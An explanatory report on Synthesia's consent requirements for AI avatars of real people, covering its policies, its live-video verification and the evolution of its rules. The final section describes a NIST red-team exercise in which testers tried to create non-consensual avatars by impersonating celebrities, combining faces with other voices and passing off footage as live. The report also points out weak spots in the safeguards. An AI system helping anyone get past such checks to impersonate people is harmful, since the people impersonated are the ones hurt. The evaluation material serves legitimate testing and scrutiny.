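# Synthesia's consent requirements for avatars of real people

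## What does Synthesia's consent rule cover, and where does it come from?

Synthesia is a London company that sells software for making videos without a camera. A customer types a script, and a realistic speaking figure, which the company calls an avatar, performs it. Researchers and entrepreneurs from University College London, Stanford, Cambridge and the Technical University of Munich founded the company in 2017. Most of its customers are businesses that want training films and internal announcements. In 2022 Synthesia told Ofcom, the British communications regulator, that more than 10,000 companies used its platform. By June 2025, according to Fortune (2025), it had more than 65,000 customers, 500 employees and over $330 million of venture capital, and 150,000 users had made avatars of themselves in the previous year.

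Synthesia will not turn a real person into an avatar unless that person has explicitly agreed. The rule addresses the risk that software used to copy a willing employee's face and voice could just as easily copy someone's without their consent.

### The kinds of avatar and the wording of the rule

Synthesia's head of policy, Voica (2026), divided the company's avatars into two types in *New security, privacy, and product policy updates for Synthesia 3.0*. Stock avatars are available to all customers. Some are modeled on paid actors, who must consent. Synthesia generates the others with AI, so there is no actor to ask for consent.

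Custom avatars belong to a single customer. A user can make a personal avatar at home from one photo or a short video, while a studio avatar requires professional filming or a very good home set-up. Both copy a real person, who must consent even if someone else pays for the account. A user can also design a custom avatar with an AI-generated face, which needs no consent as long as the face isn't a real person's. Farley's help-centre article, *What is a custom avatar?*, defines the term more narrowly, as a copy of a real person, and directs anyone who wants a cartoon figure to a different tool.

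Synthesia sets out the rule formally in its *AI Governance Practices*, which requires a person to agree before their "voice or likeness is cloned for an avatar". The rule applies to both stock and custom avatars. Synthesia uses stronger wording on its governance portal for corporate buyers, where *Our AI Governance Framework* states that no one's video, voice or likeness "is ever used to create an avatar without explicit ...". The documentation is normally a consent video that the person records live.

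### What the customer has to do

These statements concern Synthesia's own conduct, but the contract leaves much of the work to the customer, usually an organisation and often the employer of the person on screen. Synthesia's *Customer Terms of Service* require a customer that authorises the creation or use of a custom avatar of a real person to ensure that the person is of legal age and "has provided free and informed consent". Because this covers use as well as creation, the duty continues after filming. The customer must also collect any other consents it needs and explain its avatar policies to its staff.

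Synthesia's *Privacy Policy* divides responsibility under data protection law in a similar way. It treats the sample (the photo, video or audio from which Synthesia builds the avatar) as the customer's data. The customer is the "controller", the party that decides why and on what legal basis the data is processed. Synthesia takes responsibility for the consent video, which it compares with the sample to confirm that both show the same person.

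So an employer has to vouch that its own employee agreed freely. This is awkward because an employee can give clear recorded consent only because a manager asked and refusing seemed unwise, and very little of that would show on the recording. In April 2026 Synthesia published a model policy to help customers with such questions. According to *Scaling Avatars adoption responsibly with our new Avatar Governance Framework* (2026), the policy covers when an organisation needs consent and what form the consent should take. An accompanying framework also covers what happens to an avatar when the employee leaves.

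The contract also sets out who pays if consent is missing. Synthesia will defend a customer against a claim that a stock avatar violates the actor's right to privacy or publicity (roughly, a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity), but not against claims that arise from custom avatars. The customer must defend Synthesia when someone alleges that the customer's use of an avatar broke the acceptable use policy, except to the extent that Synthesia's own breach of contract caused the claim. This gives the customer a financial reason to get consent right. The contract has no third-party beneficiaries, so an employee depicted in an avatar cannot enforce it and has to rely on the law or on Synthesia's complaints process. If a custom avatar breaks the contract, Synthesia will in most cases ask the customer to remove it first, but reserves the right to step in if the customer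 does nothing or if it sees a credible risk of harm.

Synthesia binds itself to the published rule by promising its customers that it will follow its governance practices "in good faith and all material regards". It may update those practices, but it warrants that no update will materially reduce the protection of the customer or the customer's data. The person on screen benefits from that warranty only indirectly.

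Synthesia's *Acceptable Use Policy* adds duties about what an avatar may do once it exists. Customers must moderate the use of voices and likenesses so as to respect the rights of individuals. Some uses call for "appropriate consent from the individual" behind a custom avatar:

- paid advertising on social media
- news broadcasts, fundraising, political campaigns and commentary on current events
- content likely to make viewers think that the person really holds an opinion or has a medical condition

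Agreeing to become an avatar is therefore not the same as agreeing to appear in a campaign advertisement.

Synthesia's policy forbids impersonation that is meant to deceive or likely to mislead, but only in content made on a "non-enterprise" plan. In 2022 Synthesia told Ofcom that its terms prohibited impersonating another person or entity, with no such exception. The company gives no reason in the policy for exempting enterprise customers. The exemption probably has a limited effect, since those customers are still subject to the consent requirement and to the bans on fraud and on violating privacy or publicity rights.

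### The 3Cs

The consent rule is part of "consent, control, and collaboration," a motto that the four founders adopted internally in 2017, according to Synthesia (2026). The motto later became known as the 3Cs.

At first, consent meant getting explicit permission from the actors behind Synthesia's stock avatars. As customers began to order avatars of their own people, Synthesia also added an identity check. It would start work on a custom avatar only after checking that the person who submitted the request was the person in the footage.

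Control meant deciding what people could make with the technology. Synthesia checks scripts and videos before it generates anything, whereas social networks usually act after publication. It also does not release the underlying models. Customers can export finished videos from its editor, but they cannot run an avatar elsewhere.

Collaboration meant working with regulators, researchers and industry bodies. One of these is the Content Authenticity Initiative, which Adobe started in 2019.

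The public record supports the early date for consent better than for the full set of three. The company first became known for altering real footage. In April 2019, *Did you know David Beckham speaks nine languages?* (Oakes, 2019) described a 55-second charity film in which Synthesia's software matched the footballer's lips to other speakers' voices. Beckham sat on the charity's leadership council and performed for the camera, so nobody doubted his agreement, but Oakes also reported fears that others would use the software to doctor footage of politicians. That September, Feed Magazine's *Synthesia AI* quoted the ethics page of Synthesia's website, where the company called for "technological security mechanisms to ensure all content created is consensual". The following year, Futurism's *Lights, Camera, Program*, drawing on Wired's reporting, noted that the company obtained consent before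 digitally reconstructing anyone.

Synthesia's *AI Research* still states the rule more firmly: "We will never re-enact someone without their explicit consent." The company applies this even to satire of politicians and celebrities. Viewers who recognize the satire are not deceived, but Synthesia still refuses because the person did not agree to the copy.

In its 2022 submission to Ofcom, Synthesia wrote that it did not allow the re-enactment of an individual without "explicit recorded consent". Because the consent must be recorded, a person could later check whether the company had kept its promise. Synthesia also planned to add "Know Your Customer" checks, like those banks run on new clients. It did not use the three-word motto in the submission.

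Synthesia was a launch partner of *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, a voluntary framework for organisations that build, create or distribute AI-generated media. The framework comes from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members come from universities, civil society, industry and the media. According to the Partnership's *How AI video startup Synthesia is scaling up content moderation*, it gave Synthesia a frame of reference for putting its motto, the 3Cs, into effect. In *Launching a new framework for Responsible Practices for Synthetic media* (2024), Synthesia noted that the framework has recommendations on informed consent for the people depicted, and presented its own rule as a way of carrying them out. The date on that post is misleading, since Voica (2024), in *The Partnership on AI publishes Synthesia's case study on responsible use*, placed the launch a year before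 March 2024.

By 2025, Synthesia was also using the 3Cs as sales material. Markota (2025) explained in *Translating responsible AI principles into practice with our new AI Governance Portal* that the legal, privacy and compliance teams of large customers had joined the buying process and wanted evidence. That June, Synthesia launched a portal that gathered its policies, certificates and safeguards in one place, with the 3Cs as the guiding framework.

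### From the 3Cs to the 3Rs

A year later, on 5 June 2026, Synthesia changed the headings to "Review, Report, and React", or the 3Rs. Review means sorting uses by risk, before and after launch, so that an attempted impersonation gets more scrutiny than an internal training clip. Report means being able to trace who made a piece of content and for which organisation, and deciding who is accountable for what. React means detecting and responding to misuse, and correcting the company's filters when they block legitimate work.

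Synthesia gave two main reasons. First, six years earlier it had built most of its AI itself and controlled the whole chain from research to product. It now also uses image and video models from other companies, so those suppliers handle some of the safeguards. Second, Synthesia is certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, and wanted a framework that a customer's lawyers and procurement staff could audit against evidence.

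Both reasons are plausible, and the first bears directly on consent. The rule works when a real person supplies a sample and can be asked for consent. Nobody supplies a sample when a user generates a face with an outside model, so Synthesia depends partly on that model's checks to stop the user from reproducing a real person's face.

Synthesia says the 3Cs "are not being retired". Its current pages keep the consent rule but give it less prominence. The headings of *Our commitment*, the main ethics page, are now the 3Rs. Consent appears further down, in an answer to a question about deepfakes, where the company lists "consent requirements for avatars" among the safeguards that "remain core". The company also assures enterprise customers that their contractual commitments have not changed. In the instructions to users, Farley requires explicit consent from anyone whose likeness goes into a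 custom avatar.

The June 2026 change looks like a change of presentation, but not a trivial one. Consent is a promise to the person depicted, while review, report and react are steps a company takes to manage risk, and Synthesia addresses them to the people who buy its software. An ISO 42001 certificate covers the management system, so it isn't evidence that the person behind a particular avatar consented.

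### Where the rule stops

The rule covers copying a particular person's face or voice to make an avatar that performs as that person. It does not cover everything Synthesia's models learn from. Before the software can animate anyone, the company has to train it on many recordings of people speaking and moving, a stage called pre-training. For this, Synthesia uses performances it commissions from paid actors and models, performances it licenses, and "performances made public".

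"Explicit consent" does not describe the whole system, because Synthesia does not claim that everyone in the last group consented. The company does not define that group and keeps the details of its datasets confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whose performances are in it. A person's public video might help train a model on how eyebrows move during a question. This would not break the consent rule, because it would not produce an avatar of that person.

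Synthesia does not pre-train its models on customers' scripts, samples or videos. If a customer instructs it in writing, it may fine-tune a model on a sample, which means adjusting the model to reproduce the person in that sample.

Voica described a flat prohibition on avatars of celebrities, public figures and deceased people. The dead are excluded because they can't complete Synthesia's consent process. The company's *Photo Avatars Content Moderation* requires the person in the photo to appear in a live consent video and read out a passcode, and it makes no provision for an heir to do this instead.

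Footage of living public figures is easy to find, and most of the people who want to use it are not the people in it. Synthesia therefore treats an attempt to make an avatar of a celebrity or an executive as a warning sign of impersonation. Its chief executive, Victor Riparbelli, told Fortune (2024) that it was "impossible" to take someone's YouTube video and clone them on Synthesia.

The prohibition is less absolute than Voica's wording suggests. Farley rules out an avatar of a celebrity or politician only "without their consent". According to Synthesia's *Responsible AI*, James Cleverly let the company copy his face and voice while he was UK Foreign Secretary. Famous people can evidently become avatars if they agree to it, so the exclusion of living public figures is the general consent rule applied with more suspicion.

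## How does Synthesia check that the person has agreed?

The person records a short statement of consent on camera. Synthesia's main check is to use software to compare that recording with the photo or footage from which the avatar will be made. If both show the same person and the recording looks live, Synthesia builds the avatar. This process is most automated for personal avatars.

### From sample to approval

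The user first supplies a sample, either a photo or a video. A photo sample is one clear picture of one person, and the user can add a voice recording if the avatar should speak in that person's own voice. Synthesia refuses AI-generated images, illustrations, mannequins, dolls, and photos edited heavily enough to hide who is in them. For a video sample, according to Synthesia's *Create an Avatar*, the user can record with a webcam or upload one to five minutes of natural talking, filmed in a single take with nobody else in the foreground.

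For personal avatars, the person has to record the consent video live. Synthesia does not accept an uploaded consent video, even when the sample itself was uploaded. The proof of consent has to come from this video because an uploaded sample can be years old and anyone might have it, as with a portrait from a company website.

In *How do I create my Personal Avatar?*, a help-centre guide to the video route, Diaz-Gomes explains that the person reads a script from the screen, ticks a box agreeing to biometric processing, and submits the recording. The spoken statement records their agreement to become an avatar, while ticking the box lets Synthesia measure their face and voice, both to build the avatar and to run the comparison. If someone refuses, Synthesia takes no measurements and they cannot make a personal avatar.

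For photo avatars, the statement has to make clear that the person understands that Synthesia will use their likeness to create a digital avatar, and that the avatar can then generate videos. Synthesia wants this consent to be "explicit, informed, and unambiguous", but its moderation guidelines do not require the statement to cover who will write the scripts, what the videos will be about or how long the avatar will exist. An employee who wants narrower terms has to settle them with the employer.

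The person must also read out a passcode. Synthesia doesn't explain why, but such codes are usually meant to stop someone from submitting an old recording of the person, which wouldn't include a newly issued code. This only works if the code changes with each submission, and Synthesia doesn't specify whether it does.

Software then extracts "face geometry, voice properties or other measurements" from the sample and the consent video and compares them. Synthesia may use outside vendors for this, and names Amazon Web Services as one. If the sample is a photo, the software compares only the face unless the user has also added a voice sample. The company's privacy policy does not include an error rate for the comparison or specify how close a match has to be.

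Synthesia also runs a liveness check, which means that it looks for signs of a real person performing at the camera and for signs of tampering. It can reject a photo avatar on any of these grounds:

- The photo and the consent video show different people.
- The video shows a screen, a still image or playback, or it looks edited or staged.
- The consent is missing, unclear or incomplete, or the video cuts off too early.
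- The person appears confused, coerced or uncertain.
- Somebody else appears or speaks, which leaves doubt about who is consenting.
- The submission seems to use another person's likeness without authorisation.

In the last case, moderators may escalate the submission instead of rejecting it. A user whose submission fails can try again with a new photo and a new consent video.

Coercion is the ground for rejection that most needs a human observer. Yet a photo avatar is usually ready within minutes, and Synthesia's *How do I create Personal Avatars from photo?* mentions manual review only "in rare cases", so moderators can hardly be watching most submissions. Software would have to detect reluctance in the submissions they do not watch, and the moderation guidelines do not describe any that can. Even a moderator would probably catch only blatant cases, such as a person who visibly hesitates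 or takes instructions from someone off camera.

A user who dislikes the result and wants a new version of the avatar has to record consent again. Synthesia does not describe this step for changing the avatar's clothes or background, or for generating footage of it performing an action.

### How the three routes differ

A studio avatar takes more work. Farley's *How do I create a Studio Express-1 avatar?* asks for three complete takes of a performance script, preferably on green screen, with happy, sad and excited passages. The performer separately records their consent by reading a set text to the camera in their native language, and Synthesia provides translations of the text. The customer then uploads all four files.

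| Route | Sample | Consent step | Who or what checks it | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | One photo, with an optional voice sample | Live video with passcode, plus consent to biometric processing | Software, with staff review in rare cases | Minutes |
| Video | One to five minutes of continuous footage | Live video with passcode, plus consent to biometric processing | Software; Synthesia does not specify how often staff review it | About one business day |
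| Studio | Three filmed takes of at least two minutes each | Uploaded recording of a set text | Staff | One to five business days, or two to seven if filmed in a Synthesia studio |

Synthesia offers studio avatars to people who refuse biometric processing, because staff check studio submissions by hand. These people avoid the automated comparison, though the company presumably still has to model their faces to animate them. An employee who refuses the comparison also needs an employer willing to pay for a studio avatar. A Studio Express-1 avatar costs $1,000 a year and requires an annual plan, whereas the cheaper plans include several personal avatars at no extra charge.

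The manual check is not clearly stricter. A member of staff looks at the submission, which doesn't happen for most photo avatars. But the consent recording is uploaded, and Farley doesn't mention a passcode or a requirement to record live. Synthesia also relies on the customer who submits the footage to confirm that the actor understands what will happen to their likeness.

In November 2026, Synthesia (2026) also announced an "interactive clone" that a user creates by talking to a virtual interviewer and can share with anyone by link. The announcement does not describe how the person consents, but the general consent rule should apply because the clone copies a real face and voice.

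### What "identity verification" means here

When Synthesia refers to verifying a person's identity, it means that its software compares two recordings and decides whether they show the same person. The software doesn't need to know the person's name, and none of the published steps includes a check of a government identity document. This is narrower than identity verification at a bank, which usually means establishing who a customer is, often from a passport or driving licence.

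If a stranger takes a woman's photo from a networking site and tries to turn it into an avatar, the attempt should fail, because the stranger has to appear in the consent video and the faces won't match. The check doesn't require identifying either person. It is arguably a better test of consent than a passport check, which would establish the woman's name without showing that she had agreed.

The comparison can't establish that the person works for the company that owns the account, or that they are old enough to consent. A document could help with both. Synthesia requires studio performers to be at least 18 and people who make photo avatars to have reached legal age where they live, but it relies at least partly on their word. Under its *User Terms of Service*, users declare that they are 18 or over, or that they have authority to consent for the person whom the customer invited. A document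 check would also give Synthesia a named person to pursue if a consent video later turned out to be fraudulent.

In 2022, Synthesia planned "Know Your Customer" checks on the buyer of the software, rather than the person shown in the avatar. Nothing it has published confirms that it introduced them. Its current privacy policy lists the details it collects from people who open accounts, pay or get in touch, including names, email addresses, employers and payment information, but not identity documents. Its governance practices don't mention such checks either. Synthesia may still vet large corporate customers during the sale without publishing the procedure.

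### Who answers for the biometric data

Synthesia handles the sample as the customer's "processor", on the customer's instructions, but it is the controller of the consent video. The two recordings of the same person therefore have separate legal bases, which has practical consequences if that person changes their mind.

For the consent video, Synthesia relies on "legitimate interest", a ground in European data protection law that allows processing unless the person's own interests and rights outweigh the reasons for it. Synthesia's reason is to protect people from misuse of their likeness. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives special protection to biometric data used to identify someone, so Synthesia also asks for explicit consent. It needs the same consent where Illinois's biometric privacy law applies.

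The customer might choose consent as its legal basis for the sample and the avatar, but it doesn't have to. If an employer relies on consent and the employee withdraws it, the employer loses its basis for continuing. If the employer relies on its own legitimate interests instead, the employee has to object, and the objection can fail. So an employee's on-camera statement satisfies Synthesia's rule, but the employer's legal right to keep using the avatar may not depend on it.

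Synthesia keeps the measurements it uses for matching until it has a result, which usually takes a few minutes. It keeps the biometric data behind the avatar for as long as the avatar is available on the platform, unless the customer instructs otherwise. After that it destroys the data and requires its vendors to do the same, except for anything the law requires it to keep. It also promises not to sell biometric data. The *Synthesia Privacy Policy* dated 1 October 2026, archived by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, gives the same periods.

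These periods cover the measurements, but the consent video seems to fall under a looser rule. Synthesia classes it as "Other Information", which has no fixed time limit, and may keep it for as long as it needs, including to demonstrate compliance or resolve a dispute. Some people will dislike that, but deleting the video within minutes would make later complaints much harder to settle, because it is the best evidence that the person agreed or that somebody else pretended to be them.

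### An employer asks an executive for an avatar

On Synthesia's Enterprise plan, any member of a workspace, the firm's shared area on the platform, can by default request an avatar of another person without giving that person an account. Administrators can switch this feature off. To send a request, the member enters the person's name and email address, chooses the photo or video route, and can add a message.

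Synthesia emails the director a single-use link that expires seven days after the manager creates the request. If the director misses the deadline, the manager has to send another. The link opens a page outside the main software, where the director supplies either a short video or a photo and voice sample, and records consent. The page doesn't save progress, so the director has to finish in one sitting. Both receive an email when Synthesia starts generating the avatar and another when it is ready.

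The manager also gets a copy of the link, but having it isn't enough to impersonate the director. If the manager opened it and uploaded the director's portrait, the consent video would show the manager's own face and the comparison should fail. Because the consent video is recorded live, Synthesia can suggest requests as a way to obtain avatars of executives while its moderators treat attempts to copy executives as a red flag.

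Synthesia's documentation conflicts on who owns the finished avatar. Synthesia states in its help centre that the requester (the manager) owns it. According to its developer documentation, if the director opens a Synthesia account with the email address that received the request, Synthesia recognises the director as the "rightful owner" and moves the avatar to that account. The manager then loses access, and the director has to contact support to keep sharing the avatar. Both statements can be true if the manager owns the avatar until the director signs up, but Synthesia does not mention that possibility in the help centre.

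The difference determines how easily the director can withdraw consent. Diaz-Gomes's *Avatar Policy Foundation* distinguishes the "Talent", whose face or voice the avatar copies, from the "Owner", who manages the rights. It tells customers that individuals can review and revoke permissions at any time, but also that only the owner can revoke access or delete the avatar. Both statements are true if the director is the owner. Under the help-centre rule, the director isn't the owner and has to ask the manager or an administrator to do either.

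According to the developer documentation, the director can open an account, take over the avatar and delete it without anyone's permission. This is a much stronger right, but the director has to know about it and still have access to the email address the manager used. That will probably be a work address, which the firm can close when the director leaves, and a departing executive may have the strongest reason to want the avatar deleted.

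Sharing the director's avatar lets more people make videos in which the director appears to speak. According to Synthesia's *Avatars*, an owner can share an avatar with chosen colleagues or the whole workspace, and shares the cloned voice separately. The owner of a photo avatar can share the underlying person, which lets colleagues create new outfits, or only a particular outfit, which doesn't. The owner can end this access at any time, but videos that colleagues have already generated remain unchanged.

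If the director does have an account in the firm's workspace and then leaves, the avatar stays there. Synthesia's *Who has access to my custom avatar?* says the workspace administrator controls it and the organisation is responsible for having the right to keep using the person's face and voice, "including their consent where required". Colleagues who already had access can keep making new videos with it. If the director asks Synthesia to remove the avatar, Synthesia passes the request to the administrator, so the former employer decides, at least in the first instance.

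An owner can delete a personal avatar from its menu but must email support to delete a studio avatar. Diaz-Gomes's *What is the time frame to complete a deletion request?* gives a limit of 90 days for permanently removing all copies, followed by written confirmation. The same limit applies when a customer closes its account without asking for deletion.

None of this withdraws finished videos. The firm can keep showing last year's quarterly updates after the avatar is gone, although it can't regenerate them without choosing a replacement avatar. Synthesia's *Data Request Policy* refers individuals who want something removed to the customer. A director who wants an old video taken down therefore has to persuade the former employer, or show Synthesia that the video violates its policies or the law.

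## How did the rules change as avatars became more expressive and easier to make?

Synthesia's consent rule hardly changed between 2020 and 2026, although its avatars changed a great deal. Synthesia changed the evidence of consent it relies on and what customers may do with each kind of avatar, but none of the launch announcements from April 2024 onwards contains a new rule about who has to consent.

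### From a studio session to one photo

Synthesia began with lip-syncing and dubbing tools for the entertainment industry and switched to avatars for corporate clients in 2020, according to *An AI startup made a hyperrealistic deepfake of me* (Heikkilä, 2024), a first-hand report for MIT Technology Review. The early avatars looped their movements and, according to heise online's *Synthesia*, always copied real people. In 2022 Synthesia used both moderators and software to screen videos, but it did not specify in its submission to Ofcom that year who checked the consent recordings. Staff still check studio submissions by hand, a practice that may be left over from that period.

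On 22 April 2024, Synthesia launched "expressive" avatars, which run on its Express-1 model (Synthesia, 2024). The model predicts facial expressions and movements from the script, so an avatar can give a performance that the person never gave. Synthesia restricted the content that customers could make, enlarged its safety teams and invested in spotting bad actors early, but it announced no change to its consent requirements. Heikkilä reports that the company had already tightened its verification and content moderation after researchers found pro-China misinformation made with its avatars in 2023. Those changes may have included the consent check.

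Two months later, Synthesia (2024) let customers choose between a studio shoot and a recording made at home with a webcam or phone. It presented the home version as an improvement on an existing webcam product, so avatars made at home predate this launch. A reporter for GZERO Media (2024) recorded himself at his kitchen table in ten minutes and had his avatar a day later.

The home version went on general sale on 31 July 2024 under the name Personal Avatars. Solai (2024) explained in *Personal Avatars allow you to create custom AI avatars* that users recorded or uploaded two minutes of footage and then recorded a second video to give their consent. The separate consent video was therefore in place by mid-2024 at the latest.

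By March 2025 Synthesia was testing avatars made from photos, a feature that Tom's Guide introduced to consumers in *Synthesia just launched the most realistic Selfie Avatars I've ever seen*. Synthesia's *Selfie Avatars* asks for 5 to 20 photos and a recording of the person reading a consent script and a passcode. Synthesia may have added the passcode around this time, since Solai's earlier launch announcement didn't mention one and avatars made from video now require one too. But a launch announcement could easily leave out such a detail.

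In September 2025 Synthesia released Express-2, which gives avatars full bodies and hand gestures and clones a voice without extra training. Hill (2025), the company's technology chief, wrote in *Express-2 is Synthesia's next chapter for full-body, expressive AI avatars* that the existing safeguards "carry through". He announced no new consent rule.

On 1 October 2025, Synthesia (2025) announced that users could make a personal avatar from a single image, or an entirely new avatar from a written prompt. In June 2026, Synthesia still described personal avatars in its help centre as made from footage, and listed the multi-photo version separately as a beta. In its product documentation, Synthesia now recommends using photos and labels the video method "legacy". Its guidelines for photo avatars list detailed grounds for rejection, but still require the consent of the person pictured, as the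 earlier rules did. When Synthesia (2026) launched Express-3, with more lifelike movement, in July 2026, the announcement did not mention consent.

### Why the sample matters

Heikkilä's studio session in April 2024 shows how much cooperation a sample used to require. A stylist checked her clothes and a make-up artist tidied her hair. A director then had her roll her head and eyes, say a sentence chosen for its mouth movements, and read one script in several moods. Nobody could do all this without noticing, so the footage is some evidence that the person took part, even before anyone looks at a consent recording.

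Footage that a customer films for a studio avatar is weaker evidence of consent than footage filmed with Synthesia staff in the room. Such footage is still hard to get without the performer's help, because repeated takes of a set script aren't available online.

A user could easily find a few minutes of someone else talking to a camera, such as a conference talk or a YouTube video, and upload it to make a personal avatar. In 2024, the consent video was therefore already the main safeguard against unauthorized avatars when users uploaded footage. Making avatars from photos extends the problem to almost everyone, since many people who have never given a talk have a portrait online.

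For a photo avatar, the live consent video is therefore the only proof of consent. If the software wrongly matches two faces or accepts a fake recording as live, the sample provides no second check, and staff seldom review the submission.

Photo avatars can also do more than avatars made from video. The legacy video avatar repeats the gestures in the person's own footage. For a photo avatar, Synthesia's software generates the movement, and the user can change the outfit and setting or create clips of the avatar performing an action. Synthesia's October 2025 announcement gave walking, driving and cooking as examples. Yet the spoken consent statement doesn't have to mention any of these capabilities.

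Synthesia's consent rule stayed the same, but what people were consenting to expanded. In the studio, Heikkilä read out a passage allowing her cloned voice to be used on one named account, which belonged to Synthesia's head of policy. The photo guidelines don't require consent to be that narrow.

### Different content rules for stock and custom avatars

An actor behind a stock avatar agrees to become an avatar but doesn't approve each customer's script, so Synthesia rules out certain subjects in advance. In 2022, it told Ofcom that customers could not use stock avatars for content about tobacco, gambling, religion, race, politics, gender or sexuality, or to share first-person experiences. It said these were subjects the actors "might not want to associate with". According to Heikkilä, the actors' contracts let Synthesia use an avatar for three years, after which it asks the actor whether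 to renew and deletes the data if the actor declines.

The limits are also meant to prevent misinformation, and Synthesia tightened them for that reason after the propaganda videos came to light. Synthesia's *Navigating the complexities of content moderation* (2024) credits findings by the research firm Graphika for its bans on political content with stock avatars and on news-like content from non-enterprise accounts. The first ban is puzzling because the company had told Ofcom two years earlier that it already prohibited political content. Perhaps it broadened the ban or started enforcing it properly.

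On 10 October 2024, Synthesia restricted political content to enterprise users (Voica, 2024, *Introducing new guidelines for political content on Synthesia*). Synthesia's *Introducing Futuresafe, our new responsible creation report* describes a tighter rule, under which only enterprise users with custom avatars can make political or news-like content, after extensive security checks. This gives Synthesia a known customer to hold responsible and keeps the likenesses of stock actors out of other people's political content.

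The current limits come from the acceptable use policy and from Farley, in *Why can't I use stock avatars for my content?*:

| Use | Stock avatar | Custom avatar of a real person |
|---|---|---|
| Paid advertising on social media | Only with Synthesia's written consent | With the person's consent |
| News broadcasts, political campaigns, commentary on current events | Only with Synthesia's written consent | On certain plans, with the person's consent |
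| Content likely to make viewers think the person really holds an opinion or has a medical condition | Enterprise plans only | With the person's consent |
| Internal training about age-restricted products | No | Yes, subject to content moderation |
| Advertising age-restricted products | No | No |

The rule on opinions doesn't fit the pattern. The policy lets an enterprise customer present a stock actor as personally holding a view without asking the actor. To do the same with a custom avatar, the customer needs the consent of the person it depicts, so stock actors have less protection here. Farley's article rules out opinions and endorsements by stock avatars and mentions no exception for enterprise plans, so a customer who reads both documents could reasonably be confused.

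In April 2026, Voica wrote that stock avatars follow "typically more restrictive" policies and custom avatars "a more relaxed set of rules", but also that "our moderation standards remain consistent across Avatar types". These statements are compatible if "consistent" refers to a common minimum. Most of the acceptable use policy, including the bans on fraud, harassment and adult entertainment, applies to every avatar, and stock avatars have extra limits. Farley also states in *Guidelines for Using Stock and Personal Avatars in Videos* that all content goes through moderation regardless of avatar type.

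The statements conflict if "consistent" means that the same script gets the same decision. For example, a brewery might make a training film about distributing its beer. Moderators should reject the film if a stock avatar presents it, but they can accept it if a personal avatar of the warehouse manager does. Diaz-Gomes, in *Disagreeable Content*, describes a class of "restricted content" that works this way. If the brewery puts both avatars in one film, the stock avatar's part can get the entire video rejected. Voica's claim of consistency is true of the shared prohibitions, but it is misleading as a description of what customers will experience.

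### AI-generated faces

Synthesia markets AI-generated faces partly on not needing anyone's consent, and advertises stock avatars of this kind as having "no consent risks". It also makes them to order within seven days. In *Synthetic Avatars*, Synthesia promises customers that they won't need likeness agreements or have to worry about it retiring the avatar. This would appeal to a business that has had to replace a presenter because an actor didn't renew.

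Users can also design a face themselves in Avatar Builder, which Synthesia launched in July 2026. They write a prompt or start from a preset, generate up to four options and save one. According to Synthesia's product page, the results range "from cartoon to fully lifelike". Nobody records a consent video, because the avatar isn't supposed to depict a real person.

The risk is that a face generated from a prompt resembles a real person. This could happen by chance, and no consent procedure could prevent it, since neither the user nor Synthesia would know whom to ask. A user could also do it on purpose, by naming a politician in the prompt or describing a colleague feature by feature.

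Voica acknowledged in an April 2026 post that, because the faces come from another company's image model, Synthesia is "increasingly dependent on model-level checks" to detect and block attempts to copy someone without consent. Synthesia also keeps its own controls and had completed red team tests aimed at limiting harmful content. Voica did not name the model providers or give the test results, so customers cannot judge from the post how often the checks fail.

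These checks probably protect celebrities better than private individuals. A filter on an image model has to recognise that a prompt or a face refers to a real person. It can do this for celebrities, whose names and pictures are widely available, but it will probably miss private individuals, who are also the people a resentful colleague or former partner is most likely to target. Synthesia's comparison of a photo with a consent video can protect both groups.

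It is difficult to copy a private person's face with a text prompt, because words describe faces imprecisely. Reference images would make it easier. Synthesia already accepts them as "inspiration" for faces it makes to order, where its staff discuss the brief with the customer and prepare the first designs. In July 2026 it announced that Avatar Builder would soon accept them for stylised avatars, but it did not explain how it would check who was in the picture. Unless Synthesia adds something like the live consent video, the only safeguards against a user uploading a stranger's portrait would be the model provider's filters and any controls Synthesia already has.

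The content rules for these faces are also unsettled. In *Synthesia Video Licensing*, Farley puts "Stock & Synthetic" avatars under one licence that forbids paid promotion, though a generated stock face would need no limits if they existed only to protect actors. But according to the page on made-to-order synthetic avatars, those avatars get "light-touch moderation" and can be used in paid advertising. Farley may mean only the generated faces in the stock library, but the article doesn't make that distinction. Voica counts a user-designed face as a custom avatar, which would put it under the looser rules. Those rules usually depend on "appropriate consent from the individual", but a user-designed face doesn't belong to a real person who could consent.

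## Have outside tests and critics found the safeguards adequate?

The most relevant outside evidence is an October 2024 test in which invited testers tried to make avatars of people who had not consented. According to Synthesia, every attempt failed. This is encouraging, but the test was small and the organisers never published their full report. The best-documented misuse of Synthesia's avatars is a different problem, in which avatars of actors who had consented were used to deliver propaganda.

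### The October 2024 test

The test was a red team exercise, in which invited testers try to make a system break its own rules. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises evaluations of AI systems, ran it with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Four companies submitted products, and the results for Synthesia's come from its head of security, Martin Tschammer, who attended.

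The event's thirty participants were the highest scorers in an earlier online contest with 457 entrants, according to the organisers' short paper, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025). Contestants had tried to make language models give harmful food advice, get travel facts wrong or reveal film spoilers. Tschammer calls the testers security experts, and some may well have been, but skill at manipulating a chatbot is different from skill at faking a live recording of someone's face.

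The testers used dedicated accounts and first made avatars of themselves with their laptop webcams. This step matters because a system could block every impostor by refusing everyone. They then tried to make avatars of other people. Some chose celebrities or politicians, some combined one person's face with another's voice, and some tried to pass off existing footage as live. Synthesia counted more than 40 attempts to create avatars and reported that it blocked all the non-consensual ones. It did not report how often it wrongly refused a tester's own avatar.

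### How much can 40 attempts show?

Suppose every attempt to copy someone without consent has the same probability of success, *p*. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If all 40 attempts were non-consensual, the limit is about 7%. Synthesia doesn't specify how many were, and its total may include avatars that testers made of themselves. If only 20 were non-consensual, the limit rises to about 14%. If the total includes one such avatar from each of the 30 testers, about ten attempts remain, and the limit is about 26%.

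The true rate could be far below any of these figures, but the test was too small to establish that. Ruling out a success rate of 1% or more would take about 300 attempts without a success. The difference matters at Synthesia's scale. If one in every thousand of the 150,000 users a year that Fortune reported were an impostor, there would be 150 attempts. About ten would succeed at a rate of 7%, and probably none at 0.1%.

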